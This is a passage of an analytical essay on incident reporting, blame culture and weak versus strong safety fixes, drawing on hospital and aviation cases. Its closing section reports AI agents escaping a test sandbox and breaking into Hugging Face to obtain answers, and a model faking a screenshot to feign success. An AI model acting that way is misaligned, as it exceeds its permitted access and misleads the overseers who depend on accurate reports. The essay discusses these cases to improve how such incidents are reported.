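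A better test would compare doctors' and nurses' reports before and after each case, and separate admissions of one's own error from other reports. For the Vaught case, researchers could also compare Tennessee with other states, though national news coverage would have affected nurses everywhere. The prosecutions plausibly discouraged reporting, but without such comparisons nobody can say by how much.

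### What patients and families are owed

Families have a strong case against confidentiality. A hospital that knows it caused a death has a financial reason to conceal it, and privilege lets it lawfully withhold some of the evidence. Barbara Pariente, who wrote the majority opinion in the Florida case, said that Congress had not intended the Act "to act as a shield to providers" (WUSF, 2017). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in the outcome, supported the patient in the later Florida case.

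Vanderbilt's conduct shows that families have reason to fear concealment, but privilege was not the cause. The Act does not excuse a hospital from reporting a death to regulators or allow it to mislead a medical examiner. If Vanderbilt had followed the existing rules, the authorities would have learned about the vecuronium without needing any privileged analysis.

Defenders of privilege reply that hospitals can tell patients the facts and keep the analysis confidential. The Eleventh Circuit stressed that the fact of an adverse incident is not privileged, and the Supreme Court of Kentucky noted that patients can still question witnesses and request other documents. According to the AMA's *Iowa’s highest court says error-reporting document is confidential*, the Supreme Court of Iowa protected an error-reporting document, reasoning that confidentiality makes hospital staff comfortable reporting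 any safety concern.

Since 2014, NHS organisations in England have had a statutory duty of candour. When an incident causes significant harm, they must tell the patient or family what they know, apologise, explain what further enquiries they will make, and follow up in writing. Failing to notify the patient or family can be a criminal offence. An American hospital could make the same disclosures without giving up its privileged analysis if it drew the facts from the medical record and other unprotected sources.

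A legal duty does not guarantee that families learn much. Louch and colleagues describe a study of 33 endoscopy incidents that caused significant harm at one NHS trust. Staff had documented a verbal apology in 70 percent of cases and a written notification in 61 percent, and letters took a median of 33 days. The records showed that the patient or family had received the outcome of the investigation in only seven cases. In another study, most of a small group of bereaved parents had not known that the hospital formally reviewed their baby's death.

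Parents in that study also wanted to hear what the hospital had learned, which is harder to reconcile with American privilege. The Act has no exception for patients or families. If an analysis identifies the clinicians involved, the hospital generally needs all of them to agree before it can show the analysis to the family. One doctor's refusal could therefore prevent the family from learning what the analysis found.

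Facts and analysis are also difficult to separate in the first report, which may say both that the patient fell and that the nurse had looked away. Giving the patient a separate factual account would protect the nurse's own words. But the hospital would write that account, and the family could not tell whether it had left something out. A judge or an independent reviewer could compare the two documents in private and order the hospital to correct any omission. The Kentucky trial judge read both of the hospital's documents in private, but only after Jones had sued.

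## Does blame cause concealment? The evidence

Non-punitive reporting is based on the idea that people hide mistakes because they expect punishment, and would report more of them if they felt safe. The reaction to the Vaught and Bawa-Garba cases suggests that many health workers believe this, but they could be wrong.

A good test would be to stop punishing one of two similar groups of staff for mistakes, then compare the share of mistakes that each group reported. That share is much harder to measure than the number of reports, because researchers need some other way to find the mistakes that nobody reported. The best-known studies all fall short of this test, some by much more than others.

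### What nurses say about their own silence

The simplest approach is to ask staff why they don't report. Smit and Peddle (2025), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, reviewed 13 surveys and three interview studies of hospital nurses, published between 2019 and 2024, with 3,782 participants. Nurses said they feared discipline, lawsuits, and losing their jobs and their colleagues' respect. Among 325 nurses at 15 Jordanian hospitals, worry about disciplinary action was the biggest barrier to reporting. In a Saudi cancer service, 89 of 139 nurses worried about legal action and 76 about discipline.

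These answers show that fear is common, but they are weak evidence that it stops nurses from reporting, partly because nurses usually choose several reasons from a list. In an Indian survey of 60 nurses, 47 named fear of legal action as a barrier and 43 named lack of time. At least 30 must therefore have named both, and their answers don't show which reason, if either, stopped them.

People may also give the reason that makes them look best. They can blame management if they say they were afraid to report, but not if they say they couldn't be bothered. In the Saudi survey, 84 percent of nurses said they would not hide an error out of self-interest, yet 63 percent said that not wanting to get into trouble was a barrier to reporting. At least 47 percent must have given both answers.

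A better survey would check whether frightened nurses file fewer reports than unafraid colleagues who see the same number of errors. If both groups file equally often, the fear is real but has little effect on reporting. Smit and Peddle acknowledge that the studies they reviewed don't provide enough concrete evidence about how people conceal malpractice or how to prevent it.

### Edmondson's eight hospital units

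Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) examined whether well-led nursing teams made fewer medication errors. Members of eight hospital units rated their manager and their team, while trained investigators counted errors separately, so the study did not rely on people explaining their own silence. The units that rated their manager and team more highly had more detected errors, the opposite of what Edmondson expected.

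The investigators read patients' charts, but they also relied on staff to tell them about errors. Edmondson concluded that a unit's count reflected both how many errors people made and how willing they were to report them. She thought willingness might be the larger influence where errors have serious consequences.

This could reverse a ranking of units by safety. Suppose staff in an open unit make 20 errors and help investigators find 18, while staff in a frightened unit make 40 and investigators find only 8. The open unit makes half as many errors, but its recorded count is more than twice as high.

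Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to interview and observe the staff. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, she did not tell him the error counts or her hypothesis. This is the best feature of the study, because he could not have adjusted his descriptions to fit the counts. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that a nurse there who had made a mistake said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes.

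With only eight units, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and even then the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.94. The units may also have treated different kinds of patients. CIO Insight reports that nurses in the two units with the highest counts said nobody was afraid to speak up, because the drugs were so toxic that mistakes were serious. Those nurses may have been open more because of the drugs than because of their manager. More complicated drug treatment could also have led to more errors.

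CIO Insight reports that the highest count was more than ten times the lowest. If every unit had made the same number of errors, investigators must have missed more than 90 percent of those in the unit with the lowest count. That seems unlikely, since they were also reading the charts, so the units probably differed in how many errors they made as well as in how many they admitted. Edmondson's explanation allows for both. She told a meeting of the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, that the result had made her wonder whether better teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. The study makes that idea plausible and gives a good reason to distrust raw error counts, but it can't show how much of the difference in counts was due to fear.

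A larger comparison in Croatia suggests the opposite. *Culture of Blame* (Brborović, Brborović and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2014 survey of 591 doctors and nurses at a university hospital and a county hospital. Staff at the county hospital rated five aspects of safety culture significantly higher, including management's support for safety, which averaged 3.40 out of 5 compared with 2.81 at the university hospital. But only 7 percent of the county hospital staff had filed an incident report in the past year, compared with 29 percent at the university hospital.

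This doesn't refute Edmondson, because staff at both hospitals gave low scores for non-punitive treatment of errors. If they were about equally afraid of punishment, something else must explain the fourfold difference in reporting. The county hospital was much smaller and may have had fewer serious cases. Brborović and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fear of punishment kept staff from reporting, but a single survey of two hospitals cannot establish that.

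The Croatian survey also shows that attitudes can be a misleading measure of behaviour. Staff at the county hospital gave a higher average score for how often people there reported events (3.38 against 3.18), but far fewer of them had filed any reports.

### Denmark's 2001 law

A change in the law can provide better evidence, because many of the same people work under the old rules and the new ones. In 2000, Danish regulators, professional organisations and the air traffic control provider worried that people were not reporting aircraft that came too close together, especially when they were partly to blame. Parliament passed a law the following year. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that people who reported an incident within 72 hours would not face prosecution or discipline for it, and that anyone who disclosed a reporter's identity could be punished. The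 immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

Reports from air traffic control then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, attributes these figures to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider. Denmark's own account, ICAO's *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), is consistent with this. The authorities received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 24 percent, or roughly 870, came from air traffic control.

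Danish airspace almost certainly didn't become sixty times as dangerous in a year, so controllers must previously have left hundreds of events a year unreported. But the figures don't show that fear was the reason. The law also made reporting compulsory and introduced a fine for failing to report. The regulator listed the events that controllers had to report, including radio and surveillance equipment failures, for which nobody would have punished them. Some of these events had never been reported before, so the totals of 15 and 900 probably don't cover the same kinds of event.

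Pilots may be a better guide, because they already had a form for reporting safety events. Before 2001 the press could obtain these forms on request, and prosecutors could act on them. Under the new law, pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent, far less than the controllers' sixtyfold increase. The difference suggests that much of the controllers' increase came from having a proper reporting system for the first time, though pilots may also have been less afraid than controllers before the law changed. Pilots, too, had a new legal duty to report.

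The published totals don't show how many of the new reports were admissions of mistakes that nobody else had seen, rather than reports about faulty equipment or other people's errors. An increase in such admissions would be good evidence that immunity had worked, because in the earlier model of the decision to report, a fine for silence has little effect on mistakes that the authorities are unlikely to discover.

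The distinction matters because people often start by reporting others. Traficom's *Reporting culture* describes a first stage in which people mostly report misconduct or negligence by third parties. They report their own organisation's errors only later, once it has some kind of just culture. The Danish law also gave people a selfish reason to report shared incidents. If a pilot reported a situation a controller had caused, the controller was protected only if he reported it too.

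The Danish case therefore shows that immunity, confidentiality, a legal duty to report and clear instructions can together bring in many more reports. Several things changed at the same time, as they did when NASA took over American reports in 1976, so neither case shows what immunity alone would have achieved.

### Dutch controllers after a prosecution

In the Netherlands, incident reports fell after prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court. According to the aviation journalist Moxon, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility in 1998 when its pilots saw another aircraft and abandoned the take-off. Prosecutors charged three controllers. A court fined two and acquitted the third, and an appeal court later found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

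The *Safety Evolution Guide* from CANSO, a trade body for air traffic control providers, gives the number of reported incidents caused by air traffic control at the Dutch provider, LVNL, as 45 in 2000, 36 in 2001, 26 in 2002, 27 in 2003 and 45 in 2004. LVNL says that controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigators. At the time, FlightGlobal also linked the fall in reports to the prosecution.

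Reports fell 42 percent, from 45 to 26, but the numbers are small. If reports had arrived at random at a constant rate, the five yearly totals would vary at least this much about one time in twenty. This is only moderate evidence that the fall was not entirely due to chance. The figures begin in the year of the prosecution, so they don't show how many reports were normal before it. The actual number of incidents may also have changed.

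The recovery is harder to explain, because reports returned to 45 in 2004 but reporters did not get legal protection until 2006. Controllers may have become less worried as time passed without another prosecution, or because LVNL was publicly campaigning on their behalf. LVNL wanted the law changed, so it had an interest in blaming the court case for the fall. But the Dutch figures avoid one weakness of the Danish ones, because a new duty to report cannot explain a fall in reports.

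*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009) draws on 35 questionnaires and interviews with 57 people, including pilots, controllers, police, prosecutors and judges. Houtman had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to air traffic control. He found that tougher use of the criminal law was associated with less willingness to report "in some fields". At first, many pilots and controllers talked to police without legal advice, and so openly that they incriminated themselves. Later, partly because they feared prosecution, they stopped talking openly about how and why incidents had happened.

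If this is right, people may not be very afraid of prosecution until it happens to them or someone they know. A single case could then discourage reporting much more than you would expect from the small average risk of prosecution. But Houtman's evidence is mostly people's accounts of their own behaviour, and his supervisor, Sidney Dekker, was not neutral on the question.

### Training head nurses in Cairo

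Hospitals can seldom change the criminal law, but they can train managers to respond differently to errors. *From blame to learning*, published in January 2026, tested such training at the 800-bed Ain Shams Specialized Hospital. Seventy head nurses attended eight sessions of 90 to 120 minutes over a month, where they practised classifying errors, giving feedback without blame and filling in mock incident reports. The researchers surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after the programme.

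The staff nurses' answers changed dramatically:

| Questionnaire measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total silence score (9 to 45) | 31.8 | 19.7 | 2.89 |
| Silence out of fear (3 to 15) | 10.9 | 6.4 | 2.08 |
| How often they report errors (1 to 3) | 1.45 | 2.30 | 1.68 |

An effect size here is the change in the average score divided by the typical spread among individuals, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 2.89 means that the average nurse after the programme was less silent than about 998 of 1,000 nurses before it. The programme consisted of about 14 hours of classes that the staff nurses did not attend, so an effect this large would be extraordinary.

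The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without the training. The hospital was already working to meet national accreditation requirements on patient safety, which could have affected nurses' answers. The researchers were also present while people filled in the forms, and a nurse whose manager had just learned to encourage reporting could easily have guessed which answers the researchers hoped to see.

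The nurses themselves said how often they report errors, and none of the outcomes was a count of incident reports filed. The Croatian survey shows how far such answers can differ from what people file.

The published figures also contain errors. The total score on the error-reporting questionnaire after the programme is given as 17.60, but its parts add up to 16.60. A table of head nurses' knowledge accounts for only 50 of the 70. The test statistic for the fall in silence is given as 26.98, but it should be at least 29 based on the published averages and spreads for 400 nurses. The training may still have worked, but these errors are good reasons not to rely on the reported size of its effects. A stronger study would train the head nurses on half the wards first and compare the incident reports from both halves.

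### Time, knowledge and feedback

Many nurses leave incidents unreported for reasons that immunity would not address. Some don't know what counts as an incident. In one of the studies that Smit and Peddle reviewed, 52 percent of nurses thought a medication error had to be "serious" before they needed to report it. In another, from Ethiopia, 43 percent did not know where to find the form or how to submit it. Nurses in a small South Korean study saw near misses as a routine part of the job, and a senior nurse had advised that there was no need to report one.

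The same problem can affect reports of real harm. In a 2012 report, inspectors from the US Department of Health and Human Services compared patients' charts with hospitals' incident reports and found that staff had not considered most of the unreported harm reportable. This is more useful than a survey of barriers to reporting, because the inspectors started with harm they knew had occurred. Staff who concealed an incident could also say they hadn't thought it was reportable, but if that explanation was usually true, a promise not to punish anyone would have brought in few of the missing reports.

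In *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, Pramesona, Sukohar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 nurses at an Indonesian hospital that had recorded no incidents for three years, although its accreditation required a working reporting system. Some nurses feared blame, and one kept quiet to avoid being moved to another unit. But others had never been trained in reporting, and one said he had never seen a reporting form.

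The same nurse said he and his colleagues sometimes reported incidents and got no response from management. Two others also said they had reported incidents. The hospital's total of zero may therefore be partly due to a failure to record what staff said, in which case it doesn't show that everyone was silent.

The time it takes to report can remain a barrier even where few people feel blamed. Crouch, Adamson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in radiation oncology*, studied two Australian cancer centres that replaced a paper reporting system with an electronic one. They surveyed 70 staff before the change and 65 a year after it. The share who thought their department had a no-blame culture rose from 83 to 92 percent. The most common barrier in both surveys was that reporting took too long, named by 31 percent of staff before the change and 35 percent after it.

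Reports still rose by 22 percent, from 134 to 164 per 1,000 courses of treatment. Several things had changed at once, including the software, the training and the feedback staff received. Less fear may have contributed, but the proportion of staff who said they had seen or suffered negative consequences from reporting rose slightly, from 20 to 23 percent. The proportion who thought the department could learn from its reports almost doubled, from 24 to 46 percent, so staff may have reported more because they expected it to be worthwhile.

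In the earlier model, a long form adds to the drawbacks of reporting, and a manager who never replies reduces the benefits. Someone who doesn't recognise an incident never considers whether to report it. These problems can also hide the effect of fear. If a hospital promises immunity but keeps a form that takes half an hour, reports may not rise, and managers could wrongly conclude that nobody had been afraid.

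### How much fear explains, and what more reports mean

It is well established that many events go unreported and that staff in many countries give fear as one reason. Punishment probably causes some of this underreporting. A new legal duty might explain the rise in reporting in Denmark but not the fall in the Netherlands, and nurses' excuses can't explain what an observer saw in Edmondson's units without knowing their error counts. Because the studies have different weaknesses, a single flaw is unlikely to explain all their results.

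Nobody has shown how much of the silence is due to fear, and the proportion probably varies a great deal between workplaces. The growth of NASA's reporting scheme after 1979 suggests that people will report without complete immunity.

Even if removing blame leads to more reports, the increase does not show that anyone is safer. The number of reports depends on how many events occur, what share of them people notice, and what share of those they report. The invented figures below show how the same increase could come from a safer hospital or a more dangerous one.

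| | Events | Share noticed | Share of noticed events reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new programme | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| After, if the hospital is safer | 900 | 60% | 40% | 216 |
| After, if it is more dangerous | 1,200 | 60% | 30% | 216 |

To tell whether errors have changed or only the reporting of them, a hospital needs a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as a regular review of a random sample of patients' charts. Airlines and air traffic controllers can use flight data and radar for some kinds of error. Without a count like this, managers can easily misread a rise or a fall in reports. Reported incidents at LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, fell 42 percent between 2000 and 2002, and anyone who judged safety by that number would have seen an improvement. In Edmondson's study, the hospital teams that thought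 most highly of their managers tended to have higher error counts. A hospital that rewarded low counts would have penalised those teams and given every other unit a reason to report less.

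## What happens after a report arrives

A report prevents accidents only if someone with the power to remove the hazard acts on it. In 1974 United knew about a hazard near Dulles because a captain had reported it, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was meant to pass such warnings to the people who needed them, and it has sometimes done so.

### A second report from Las Vegas

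On a moonless night in the late 1970s, a pilot flying by sight called approach control at Las Vegas from 5,000 feet over Boulder City. The controller cleared him direct to the airport and let him descend to 3,500 feet. He crossed the mountains, descended, and followed a heading from the controller, but then began to worry about how close he was to the ground. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before the controller told him it was 4,800 feet, which was 1,300 feet above his assigned altitude. After he landed, he learned that he had been responsible for avoiding the ground, even while following the controller's headings.

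According to Eisenbraun, this was the second report that NASA had received of controllers sending a pilot towards high ground at 3,500 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. The misunderstanding was much like the one that led to the crash of Flight 514, because the pilot trusted the altitude he was given and the controller left it to the pilot to stay clear of the ground.

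A single report might have meant that one controller had made a mistake or one pilot had misheard. Two reports from pilots who could not have known about each other made a faulty procedure a much more likely explanation. The problem was also unusually easy to fix, because the FAA could check the altitude against a map without knowing who had reported it, and the procedure was its own. NASA's analysts tended to select such cases, because at that time they issued an alert only if the report was credible, the danger did not come from someone's negligence, and a feasible solution existed.

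Langhorne Bond argued in 1979 that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified. If that was true of Las Vegas, controllers had kept assigning an altitude that the FAA knew was dangerous. The scheme's own advisory subcommittee admitted the same year that ASRS had not yet significantly changed the organisations in the aviation system.

### Alerts, and what the other reports are for

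According to CALLBACK, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one alert for every 280 reports. Alerts were much more common relative to reports at the start. In one early quarter, NASA received 1,464 reports and issued at least 108 alerts, or about one for every 14 reports. NASA's figures for 2014 to 2023 show about 928,000 reports and 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports.

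The decline does not necessarily mean that NASA overlooks more hazards. Ten pilots may report the same faded sign, airlines now forward copies of their own reports, and many reports describe a slip that no repair could have prevented. NASA may also have set a lower threshold for alerts in 1976. But a small staff that received 408 reports per working day in 2023 could easily miss something.

NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, and it does not say how many alerts lead to action. It gives three examples of success. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. The FAA agreed to correct a chart after finding that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. After a controller at Charlotte gave a crew the wrong taxi instructions, the airport said it was working with its controllers to make sure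 they gave correct ones. The first two changes improve what pilots see, but the third relies mostly on people being more careful. To calculate a success rate, NASA would have to check later whether each hazard was still there.

Most reports never lead to an alert, but researchers can use them to study problems that no single airport could fix. NASA has used them since 2007 to study encounters with the turbulent air behind other aircraft. According to CALLBACK, ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. Airlines, regulators and journalists can also ask NASA to search the database, and the newsletter shares selected reports with other pilots.

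### Why a count of reports is not an accident rate

Reports to NASA are no better than hospital reports as a measure of whether safety is improving. Suppose 1,000 dangerous events happen in one year and people report 10 percent of them, or 100. The next year only 800 events happen, but people report 20 percent, or 160. Events have fallen by 20 percent while reports have risen by 60 percent. An analyst who assumed that people still reported 10 percent would estimate 1,600 events, twice the true number.

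A second source of information can correct this mistake. Suppose radar picks up 50 of the second year's events, and 10 of those also appear among the reports. The share reported is then about 10/50, or 20 percent, and the 160 reports imply 160/0.2 = 800 events. This works only if people are as likely to report the events that radar detects as the ones it misses. If they are more likely to report the ones it detects, the analyst will overestimate the share reported and underestimate the number of events. The analyst also has to match reports to radar tracks, which is difficult once NASA has removed identifying details.

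### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying as American Airlines Flight 5342 collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport in Washington, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

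According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to that runway, and the gap was smaller farther out over the water. The helicopter was flying too high, partly because the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The collision occurred at about 278 feet, according to the NTSB chair's Senate testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. He pointed out the jet, the helicopter's instructor said he could see it, and the controller let the crew keep clear of it by sight. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet.

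Several organisations already had evidence of close encounters near the airport.

| Source | What it recorded | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | About 18 a year describing close calls with helicopters | 2020–2024 |
| Ground receivers | About 15 cockpit instructions a month to avoid another aircraft | 2023–2025 |
| FAA radar analysis | 5.6 times a month, a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane | 2018–2025 |
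| FAA risk-detection software | 390 times a month, an airplane and a helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 |

These sources cover different events, so dividing one figure by another would not give the share that pilots reported. Many of the 390 monthly encounters probably involved crews who could see each other and passed legally. But even the 500-foot encounters happened about 67 times a year, nearly four times the number of pilots' reports.

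The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which employs the controllers, had access to most of this information, but before the crash it had not used the radar data to track close encounters. Its software produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and staff classified none of them as a near-collision. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same event. This approach was bound to miss a route that was dangerous even when everybody followed the rules.

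PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports but had no access to the FAA's proximity data. A national programme that pools airline data had found some risk near two bridges further from the airport. The programme relied on the instructions to climb or descend that cockpit equipment gives pilots, but the equipment does not issue them below 900 feet during descent. A milder alert works at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record it in the data that airlines analyse. The programme was therefore least able to detect danger where the aircraft were closest to the river.

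The Army did not take part in that programme or ask the FAA for data. The helicopter's brigade had no near-miss reports about other aircraft, though such encounters were common. The NTSB found a generally non-punitive climate in the unit, and pilots said they felt comfortable raising concerns with their superiors, so fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports. The pilots gave no reasons for not using the formal system. Some may not have known there was anything to report, since nobody routinely told helicopter operators when one of their aircraft had set off an alert in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures after finding out.

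### What the controllers had proposed

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members told the NTSB that they had raised the idea again in later years. One knew of no formal response, and another recalled hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. The NTSB could not obtain any documents recording the requests or replies, so this account relies on the members' memories.

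A later proposal is better documented. The group used reports from the FAA's own software to identify three collision "hotspots", including the place where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33, and asked the FAA to mark them on the helicopter chart. The request reached the charting office in 2023, along with proposed changes to helicopter zone boundaries meant to reduce noise. The FAA made the boundary changes but rejected the hotspots because it used that term only for places on the ground.

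The FAA took that stretch of Route 4 off its charts about six weeks after the crash. It later told the NTSB that it had also created notices alerting helicopter pilots to "cautionary areas", which sound very much like the hotspots. Both changes had therefore been possible. The 2013 proposal would have been harder to implement than the change at Las Vegas, because military, police and medical helicopters all used the route. That could have justified looking for an alternative route, but not leaving the proposal unanswered.

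The controllers understood the danger but could not change the chart. FAA managers had that power and were supposed to review the chart every year, but the agency could not produce any record that they had done so. Tower staff were also under pressure to handle more traffic and had come to rely on a "make it work" attitude.

Some FAA staff told the NTSB that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired. But between 2011 and 2023 controllers filed 520 reports about the airport through ATSAP, the FAA's reporting programme for them, and said they felt comfortable using it. The tower already knew about this hazard and had proposed a solution, though more reports might have strengthened the controllers' case.

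Warnings are easier to pick out after a crash than before one. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not easily tell whether Washington was worse than other busy airports. The NTSB has recommended that it create one and publish a database of close encounters. There was less excuse for rejecting the hotspots, because the controllers had marked the place on the map at least a year before the crash happened there.

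### Weak and strong fixes

Safety specialists often rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people's memory and attention. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, developed a widely used three-level version. The table applies it to Route 4 and to RaDonda Vaught's mistake, when she typed "VE" into a drug cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative.

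| Strength | How it works | Drug cabinet | Route 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Asks people to remember or take more care | Remind nurses to read the label | Mark a hotspot on the chart |
| Intermediate | Makes a mistake less likely or easier to catch | Require five letters before showing a drug | Give helicopters their own controller |
| Strong | Removes the hazard or makes the mistake impossible | Keep the paralysing drug out of the cabinet | Close or move the route |

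By this standard, even the hotspots that the FAA rejected were a weak fix. A strong action can also have bad side effects. If a ward does not stock the paralysing drug, staff may take longer to put in a breathing tube in an emergency, and helicopters that lose one route may crowd another. Organisations can use the ranking to decide which solutions to consider first, but they still have to test the one they choose.

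Hospitals mostly choose weaker actions. In a 2018 study, Peter Hibbert and colleagues reviewed 227 root cause analyses of serious events in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 48 percent of the 1,137 recommendations as weak, 44 percent as medium and 8 percent as strong. Seventy-two percent of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. In the review by Louch and colleagues, English managers also responded to the radiation incidents mainly with support and training.

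Training is an understandable response because a ward manager can arrange it within a week, whereas a new cabinet needs money, a supplier and the agreement of other departments. An investigator who has looked at only one incident may also struggle to justify an expensive change. But training does little for a nurse who already knows the rule and is working around a delay.

Organisations do not always carry out even weak recommendations. In 2016 the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to teach their controllers about two fatal mid-air collisions from 2015. The companies did so. The FAA gave its controllers other safety training, but said in 2022 that it did not intend to cover the two collisions in that training.

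### How a weak fix can hide the cause

Suppose staff on the nurse's ward file ten reports a month about overrides of the drug cabinet. The manager reminds everyone that overrides are only for emergencies, and the next month there are no reports. But the pharmacist's approvals still arrive an hour late, so nurses have started borrowing sedatives from other patients' supplies. The manager thinks the problem is solved, although the new habit may be more dangerous than the old one and is harder to trace. Measuring approval times would have shown that the cause was still there.

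Something similar happened on Route 4. When a jet was landing on runway 33, controllers often told helicopters to wait north or south of its path, a sensible precaution that no written procedure required. An Army pilot who had flown the route about 200 times estimated that he had met traffic for that runway fewer than ten times. Every time he got near its path, the tower had told him to wait. He said it had "never even crossed his mind" that he might conflict with a landing jet. Other pilots believed staying below the maximum altitude would keep them clear.

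The controllers' precaution prevented close calls, but it also kept pilots from discovering how little room the route gave them, so they had no reason to report the danger. On the night of the crash, the controller relied on the helicopter crew to avoid the jet instead of making them wait.

### Macrae's criticism

Carl Macrae, a safety researcher at the University of Nottingham, complained that health services collect too many reports and do too little about them. In a passage that Louch and colleagues quote, he wrote that reporting systems had concentrated on "collecting and processing large quantities of incident data". In his view, a report should start an investigation. A hospital busy logging and sorting thousands of reports has less time to find out why the incidents happened, and a rising total can look like progress even if nothing on the wards has changed.

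Hospital staff seem to share some of this frustration. In a survey of 267 staff at five English hospitals, only a third of those who had filed a report thought that the main problem had been resolved. In another survey, of 581 clinicians, some felt that reports were meant to meet targets, not to improve care. Macrae co-wrote the review that brings these surveys together, so the review is not an independent test of his argument, but other researchers carried out the surveys.

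The Las Vegas case is a reason to collect reports even of incidents that seem minor. The first report might have looked like one controller's mistake, and if NASA had discarded it, nobody would have recognised the second as part of a pattern. An organisation can avoid this by accepting reports widely and investigating only a few in depth. One endoscopy department in a large NHS trust did this with 73 incidents. It gave six a full root cause analysis, 12 a shorter one and two a structured review of the care given, and the department's lead examined the other 53. The department still has to choose the right six, and harm is not always the best guide, since the October 1974 flight into Dulles harmed nobody but still merited investigation.

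### Replying to the reporter

Feedback encourages people to report again and can also improve the fix. If a nurse hears that her manager responded to her report by sending a reminder, she can point out that approvals are still late. Reporters may also know when an organisation has misunderstood them. If the FAA had explained its objection to the word "hotspot" and invited a reply, the controllers could have suggested a different name.

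A written refusal is useful too, because someone has to give a reason and sign it. Members of the controllers' group recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not moved Route 4. If security was the obstacle, a written answer would have let the controllers propose a route that met the security needs, or take the matter to someone more senior. It would also have given later managers a record of the risk their predecessors had accepted.

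Confidentiality makes it harder to reply to individual reporters. A hospital or an airline programme that knows who sent a report can tell that person what it did. NASA returns the reporter's name soon after analysing the report, so it can't tell the reporter when an airport replies months later. Instead, it publishes lessons in CALLBACK, which is read more than 1.5 million times a year. The captain who reported a worn stop line may not learn whether the airport repainted it until she next taxis past it.

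## How AI misbehaviour is reported inside and outside developers today

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new systems in private before releasing them. If a test goes wrong, the engineers running it may be the only people who know, like the United crew that landed safely at Dulles in October 1974. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. California already required developers to report serious incidents, but a state official said the best-known of these break-ins did not meet the reporting threshold.

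### What there is to report

AI misbehaviour is conduct by an AI system that its developer did not authorise or intend. In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without supervision, in an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the test answers (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

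Engineers may also have their own mistakes to report, such as running a test with internet access that should have been offline. A team may also skip a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of skipping one with its GPT-5.3-Codex model and breaking California law. OpenAI said it had complied with the law.

A suspicious result that somebody explains away is harder to spot. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that models often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. An engineer who saw only the screenshot might record a success, and one who noticed something odd might dismiss it as a glitch. Neither mistake would have hurt anyone, but the next model to cheat might have access to something more valuable than a web app.

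### Who might stay silent

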